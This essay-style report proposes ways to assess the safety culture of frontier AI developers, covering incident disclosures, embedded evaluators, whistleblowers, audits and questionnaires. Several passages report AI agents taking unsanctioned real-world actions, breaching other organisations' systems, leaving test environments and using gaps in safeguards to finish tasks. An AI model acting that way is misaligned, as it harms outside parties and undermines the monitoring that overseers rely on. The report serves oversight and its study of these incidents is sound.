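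A company deserves more credit for disclosing incidents that no outsider would have noticed than for disclosing those it couldn't have kept quiet. Hugging Face had already reported the attack, so OpenAI had little choice but to disclose it. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public heard about them weeks or months later.

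The Australian case is the clearest example of delay. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was not necessarily illegal, because California's 15-day limit covers only reports to the state about incidents that its law counts as critical. But the operators of a breached system need to know quickly, because only they can check what the intruder accessed.

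The order of the disclosures is very weak evidence about which developer has the better safety culture. Anthropic's announcement came about a week after OpenAI's, and Meta's and Google's followed. Each announcement may have prompted the next company to search its own records, or made an admission less embarrassing. A developer that has announced nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked for them, and the same ambiguity affects near-miss reports in hospitals.

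### Assessors inside the companies

The three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Both OpenAI and Anthropic arranged for such monitors in the autumn of 2026.

Anthropic was the first AI developer to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announces that six METR staff have this access, and compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

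OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Assessment on these terms is much better than reading published documents. An assessor who works in the building can notice when people stop mentioning a fault, as a resident inspector at a nuclear plant does. But METR is there by invitation, unlike the nuclear inspectors, who are there by law. A company could decline to renew the arrangement after a harsh report, and assessors who want to keep their access know this. They also rely on staff to talk to them freely, which is why Korbak's account of his dismissal matters so much.

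METR's published work so far does not look timid. Anthropic argued in a risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR reviewed the report in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, not because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

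METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is known because Anthropic, to its credit, gave METR the examples and did not stop the criticism. Other companies' public evidence may overstate their safety just as much.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, with cases drawn at random from public lists of well-known ones. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 13 to 17 of the 30 people (43% to 57%), and 17 to 20 suffered retaliation. Half first reported the problem to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% had gone outside by their last report. A public accusation therefore often follows a long process that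 outsiders never saw.

At least 13 of the 30 worried about retaliation, 14 worried about losing social standing, and 12 doubted that anyone would act on what they said. A company that promises not to retaliate removes only the first of these reasons for staying silent.

Only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity, and two of the four lost it. Beri and Baker warn that this figure is probably too low for whistleblowers in general, because journalists prefer a story with a name and a face. Nearly half of the signatories of the *Right to Warn* letter were anonymous. Another serious gap is that the sample contains only people who were heard. With 30 cases, the share of well-known whistleblowers whose careers suffer could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters.

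The most sought-after AI researchers can lose more than most whistleblowers by leaving their jobs. Curi reports that their pay has reached hundreds of millions of dollars. But they also have less to fear, because they are scarce and another employer will probably want them. A contractor who tests models, or a junior engineer whose visa depends on the job, has no such protection and may well see things that a famous researcher does not. The public accounts probably come disproportionately from people who took less risk by speaking.

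California law protects some staff who report safety concerns. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protection as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose, and the state's law followed three months later. As signed, it bans retaliation against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that the developer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.

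Much of what staff have said in 2026 seems to fall outside these terms. A pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably not count as someone who manages safety risks. A post on X or an essay in a magazine is not a report to the attorney general, and METR is not a public authority. "We are moving too fast" is a judgement about the company's whole direction, which is hard to present as a specific danger. Other employment laws may protect some of these people. But an employee who is worried about the culture and has no particular violation to report has good reason to keep quiet, or to resign before speaking.

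### Typical or not

The number of employees who speak out may overstate or understate how widely their view is shared. If 50 of a company's 5,000 employees think it is reckless, and one in ten of them would resign publicly, there will be five resignations. There will also be five at a company where 1,000 employees think so but only one in 200 of them would do so. A reader couldn't tell from the resignation letters which company had more employees who thought it reckless.

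It is very hard to rank companies by what their staff say, because nearly all of these accounts concern OpenAI and Anthropic. Fewer employees of DeepSeek or Mistral have complained in English-language newspapers, but few people would take that as evidence of a better safety culture. Coxon is unusual in having worked recently at both of the companies he criticised, and he said that neither was acting responsibly. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly, according to Nolan, but they now run its main competitor.

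Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". How dangerous a company is depends on how capable its models are as well as how careful its staff are, so a developer could have the best safety culture in the industry and still be the most dangerous if it also had the most powerful models.

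## Which measures can be applied to AI developers

Some researchers have proposed assessing AI developers' safety culture with dedicated methods, mostly from nuclear power, because safety frameworks, resignation letters and incident disclosures were not written to measure it.

### Three proposals and a warning

David Manheim, who studies risks from new technology, argued in a 2023 preprint that most other safety measures depend on culture. An audit can help people who care about safety to improve, but people who don't care will treat it as a form to fill in, or cheat, as carmakers did on emissions tests. Manheim expected a safety culture to be hard to build in AI, because researchers disagree about the risks and because companies have taken their habits from universities and start-ups. He recommended systematic risk analysis, audits and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave.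 His argument implies that audits would work best at companies that already care about safety, though he thought they could at least expose a careless one.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators require a developer to show that its activities keep each kind of risk below a limit set by the regulator. The paper's illustrative limit for biological weapons made with AI is 1 in 100,000. As part of its case, the developer would give evidence of its safety culture or get "sufficiently high scores" from independent assessors. The paper models these assessments on the visits that teams of international experts make to nuclear plants for the IAEA.

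Moving the burden of proof is a good idea, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) calls it a cornerstone of modern nuclear regulation. But nobody knows how a culture score relates to a risk of 1 in 100,000, or therefore which score is high enough. In addition, the IAEA guide that Wasil and colleagues cite for the method is for self-assessment, which is a poor basis for a pass mark.

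*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies at four levels of depth. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | How auditors would study the organisation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Read what the company provides and ask key staff who reports to whom | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Read release checklists and logs of escalated concerns, and interview staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
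| 3 | Years | Review major decisions as they happen and assess safety culture across departments | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Make unannounced inspections and pay rewards to whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They placed the culture assessment at the third level, which they thought might be ready in early 2027 if investment began soon. But the obstacles to the third level are mostly technical, such as the need to monitor models continuously and keep tamper-proof records of training. Culture can be assessed through interviews and questionnaires, which require neither, so a developer could have its culture assessed now.

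Kroll and colleagues object to treating culture as a tool. They repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers think of culture as an operating system they can install. A company might appoint an official critic, for example, but in experiments, critics who argue against a plan only because they were assigned to have had little effect. Kroll and colleagues think a warning prevents an accident only if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat that kind of warning as decisive.

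Kroll and colleagues take their example of such an agreement from the engineers who keep large internet services running. Managers decide in advance how much failure they will accept, and once a service exceeds that "error budget", new features are delayed. Leaders can usually overrule the limit, but they must then explain their decision to everyone in writing. Kroll and colleagues admit that this works partly because outages are bad for business. Where safety costs money, they think the pressure has to come from outside.

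This objection applies more strongly to requiring a culture score than to measuring culture. If a licence depends on a score, companies will work to raise the score, whether or not their culture improves. But an assessor who checks whether anyone has managed to stop a release is measuring what Kroll and colleagues care about.

### Harm outside the building

Roofers at a careless firm may fall, but carelessness at an AI developer will probably not injure its researchers. Fortune (2026) reports that when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing took unsanctioned actions in the real world, the victims included another company, Hugging Face.

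Researchers have tested most safety climate questionnaires against injuries, but AI developers have no useful injury records. Their staff are also less reliable sources on safety than roofers, because they may never see the harm or feel in danger themselves.

Instead of injuries, an AI developer could count failures of control, such as how often an agent leaves its test environment or monitoring software misses something it should have flagged. The developer should take these counts from automatic logs where possible.

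Another replacement is the time a company takes to warn the people its model has affected. Those people can confirm when they were warned, so the company can't easily understate the delay. The Australian government waited from June to September to hear about the breach of its health portal. By comparison, the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies that sign it five days to tell officials about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

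### No agreed safe procedure

An inspector at a nuclear plant can record that a technician skipped a step in a pump test, because a procedure lists the steps. Nobody has an equally well-tested procedure for running a powerful AI agent. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that without one, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. An inspector who compared one developer's test arrangements with its rivals' in early 2026 might have found nothing unusual, although agents from four developers entered other organisations' systems that year.

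This weakens any inspection that counts departures from good practice. An inspector could instead hold each company to limits it wrote down before it knew the results. *The Nuclear Analogy* proposes that developers decide ahead of time which events they will report. A company can still write lax limits, or loosen them later.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to interpret such changes. If a company is learning, it would revise its policies after receiving new safety information. If it is drifting, as NASA was, the revisions would follow competitors' moves and the wording would become more permissive.

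The test is clever, but the timing of a revision would be hard to interpret. If rivals launch important models at random times, averaging one every two weeks, a revision made on an arbitrary day has a 63% chance of coming within two weeks after a launch. The minutes of the meeting where staff argued for the revision would be much better evidence, but only someone with access to the company could read them.

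Barkett and colleagues concede that the public record fits both explanations. They also note that AI developers talk about their own risks far more than NASA or Boeing did, but doubt that awareness is enough.

### Shares and rivals

Many employees of AI developers own part of the company. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares, 85% of his family's net worth, when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. His case shows how much an employee can have at stake, though not how much is typical.

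Someone in that position has two reasons to answer a questionnaire favourably. A bad result could lower the value of the shares if it became public, and people find it hard to believe that the thing making them rich is dangerous. Both make questionnaires less reliable, especially when the results are published.

AIWI has its own survey of staff at six large developers, and deals with the first problem by promising not to compare or rank companies. But respondents do not have to name their employer, so the survey is better suited to studying the industry than to judging one company.

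Sincere optimism can bias employees' answers even in a confidential survey. Questions about events should help more than questions about opinions, because an engineer who admires the company may still remember that the team dropped a test before the last release. Assessors could also compare employees' answers with those of contractors who own no shares, though contractors may have more reason to fear for their jobs.

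Competition makes a single visit by assessors less reliable, because a company may test carefully in a quiet month and then cut tests short when a rival launches a better model. Assessors could compare how many days testers had for each release and check whether they had fewer just after a rival's launch. If the company set its limits in advance, assessors could also count how often its leaders overruled them.

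### When a test is already an operation

Inspectors can check a nuclear plant before its start-up date. But a frontier model can cause damage while its developer is still testing it, so an inspection just before public release may come too late.

Brundage and colleagues add that a developer has many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly conclude that the developer handles its best-known model well but miss a more dangerous one that only employees use.

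The remedy is to also inspect earlier decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, give employees a new model, or let an agent run without its usual safeguards. Assessors could treat an experiment as an operation whenever the model could reach a system outside the company.

### Agents among the staff

As AI agents do more of the coding and run more of the experiments, a questionnaire for human staff covers less of the work. Agents may also fill in the questionnaire in place of staff. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers who use coding agents, required respondents to say whether a human or an automated agent was filling it in.

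Agents also weaken reporting systems. A technician who notices a failed barrier may report it, but an agent may use the gap to finish its task, and nobody will know unless a monitor or a person catches it.

How carefully people check agents' work is probably the human habit that matters most here. A developer could measure this by planting harmless faults in that work and counting how many the reviewers find. If they found 30 out of 40, the true detection rate would plausibly be between about 60% and 86%. This estimate is rough, but the developer could repeat the test every month without waiting for an accident. Reviewers would look harder if they knew a test was coming, so the developer should plant the faults without notice.

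### What ten companies can show

Suppose that assessors gave each of ten developers a culture score and later compared the scores with some measure of harm. The smallest correlation that reaches the usual 5% significance level is

r = t / √(n − 2 + t²)

where n is the number of companies and t is 2.31 for ten of them. This gives about 0.63.

Few measures of culture do nearly that well. Among ordinary work groups, climate scores correlated at about 0.24 with later injuries (ignoring the sign). If the true figure for AI developers were also 0.24, a study of ten companies would have only about a 10% chance of a significant result. Researchers would need about 134 companies to have an 80% chance. Any significant result from ten companies would greatly overstate the correlation, because it would have to be at least 0.63, more than twice the true figure.

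The absence of catastrophes doesn't help much either. Suppose that ten companies each operate for five years without one, which makes 50 company-years. The highest yearly risk p that is still compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

so p is about 6%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of years. At that rate, ten companies would have about a 46% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next year.

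The calculation assumes that every company has the same risk in every year, that their risks are independent, and that someone would notice a catastrophe. The first two assumptions are doubtful. Models become more capable, so five years without a catastrophe from weaker models are poor evidence about the sixth. Developers also use similar methods, so their risks may not be independent. In the extreme case where they would all fail together, the record amounts to only five independent years, and the limit rises to about 45%.

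To confirm a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year from safety records alone, ten companies would need 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Wasil and colleagues instead want developers to use tests and an understanding of how their models work to argue that the risk is low. A culture score could therefore be part of that argument only as a matter of judgement.

A more promising test would compare teams inside one company. Researchers could check whether teams with low safety culture scores in March were more likely to skip a required test or switch off monitoring by September. With 60 teams, a correlation of about 0.25 would be statistically significant. Teams in one company share leaders and tools, so they are not fully independent, but comparing them avoids many of the differences between companies. The test would not show whether skipped tests lead to catastrophes.

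### Who would run an assessment

Two outside organisations could run an assessment together, one that has assessed safety culture at nuclear plants or airlines and one that understands frontier models. METR and the other assessors already working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could fill the second role.

The company should not choose or pay its assessors directly. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to fund audits at their third level, and they want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A levy on all developers, with a public body choosing the assessors, would come close to this kind of funding. If a company refused access without a good reason, the assessors would say so and draw an unfavourable conclusion.

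### Six questions

The questionnaire would go to all staff, including contractors. Many existing items need new wording. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) quotes the item "It is safe to take a risk on this team" from researcher Amy Edmondson's well-known scale of psychological safety. Edmondson means the risk of embarrassment, but an AI researcher might agree because they think the item is about risky experiments.

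| Original item | Version for an AI developer | Records to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| "It is safe to take a risk on this team" (Edmondson's scale) | I can say that a safety test was inadequate without harming my career here | Pay and promotion of people who raised concerns |
| "Company management cares more about on-time delivery than my safety" (truck drivers) | My managers care more about the release date than about finishing safety tests | Tests that the company shortened or dropped |
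| "Every health and safety-related incident at this site is taken seriously and investigated" (chemical plants) | When a model does something unexpected in a test, we find out why before we continue | Incident log |
| Operators can shut down equipment when a safety device fails (chemical plants) | If monitoring failed, I could stop an agent or a training run without asking first | Who stopped what, and how quickly |
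| "Voicing concerns about safety is encouraged" (air traffic control) | The last time someone in my team raised a safety concern, they learned what happened to it | Log of concerns |
| "Command leaders permit cutting corners to get a job done" (naval aviators) | When we are busy, we approve agents' actions without checking them | Approval times and planted faults |

These versions are untested. Before using them, assessors should ask a few employees to think aloud while answering, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* did. Assessors should also check that research and product teams understand the questions in the same way. These questions are too specific to compare an AI developer with a hospital.

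*When technology is not enough* (2025) describes an assessment of this kind at a safety-critical industrial company. Sixty-two people answered a short anonymous questionnaire about cybersecurity, some staff volunteered for interviews, and the researchers reported only combined results. At an AI developer, assessors might also withhold results for any group of fewer than ten people.

A survey's promise of confidentiality has to be clear. AIWI says on its website that its survey collects no metadata, but also that its team monitors metadata on how people complete it, to weed out impostors. There may be an innocent explanation, but an employee worried about being identified could well decide not to take the survey.

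### Interviews, a release and old concerns

The assessors would pick interviewees at random from every department and include some people who had recently left. They would ask about specific events, such as the last time someone delayed a launch, because people tend to answer general questions about safety in general terms.

Assessors would also sit in on a release decision. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the European code are supposed to go ahead only when all systemic risks are at acceptable levels. Assessors should find out whether the company defined "acceptable" before it saw the test results. They should also compare the testers' original report with the summary that reached the person who decided, because NASA's doubts about the O-rings were lost between those two stages.

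A developer may handle a release decision better than usual when assessors are in the room, so the assessors would also choose an earlier decision and reconstruct it from messages and minutes.

Tracing what happened to concerns that staff had raised may be the most informative part of an assessment. Assessors could draw 30 concerns from the company's log, follow each one to its outcome, and ask the person who raised it whether the answer dealt with the problem. If 12 of the 30 never got a reply, the share of unanswered concerns in the whole log would plausibly be between about 25% and 58%. That range is too wide to rank two similar companies, but it would show a serious problem. Interviews would turn up other concerns that never reached the log.

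A case from banking shows why the outcome of a concern matters more than the reply to it. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a test that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. A log might have shown the concern as resolved, but about two and a half years later the bank collapsed after losses tied to rising rates.

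Tracing requires records. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies document every formal safety objection and answer it in writing. The European *Code of Practice* also asks signatories to keep track of key decisions about systemic risk, though not necessarily in one place.

### Repetition

*A practical guide for enhancing safety culture*, from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, recommends a cycle in which organisations measure their safety culture, analyse the results, act on them and measure again. Brundage and colleagues suggest assessing culture at AI developers once or twice a year. The next assessment should probably happen sooner if there is a serious incident.

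Fast growth makes trends in survey scores hard to interpret. Suppose that 2,000 employees give an average score of 3.4, and a year later 2,000 newcomers give 4.0. The company's average rises to 3.7 even if no existing employee has changed their mind. Assessors should therefore report long-serving and new staff separately, and keep the wording of the main questions the same from year to year.

### Who sees the results

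Only the assessors would see individual answers. Staff would get their own group's combined results, and the board and a regulator would get the full report. Brundage and colleagues similarly want boards, executives and in some cases regulators to see full reports, and the public to see a summary or a redacted version.

The public version might leave out the questionnaire score but include the response rate, the number of unanswered concerns and the progress on earlier recommendations. Many outsiders would want more, but assessors could later release old results to researchers without the companies' names, as INPO could with its plant grades.

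A published score would give managers a strong reason to coach their staff, as happened at Union Pacific. The staff surveys in the European code may already create some of that pressure. Several precautions would help:

- No bonus, licence or contract depends on the questionnaire score.
- Assessors change some of the questions each time and do not announce them in advance.
- Interviewers ask whether anyone has told staff what to say.
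- Where answers and records disagree, assessors investigate the difference and do not average it away.

Removing all consequences would turn the assessment into the kind of ritual that Kroll and colleagues warn about. The board could instead agree beforehand to delay the next release if serious concerns have gone unanswered. Managers might then send empty replies to clear the log, so the assessors, not the managers, would decide whether a concern was closed, after speaking to the person who had raised it.
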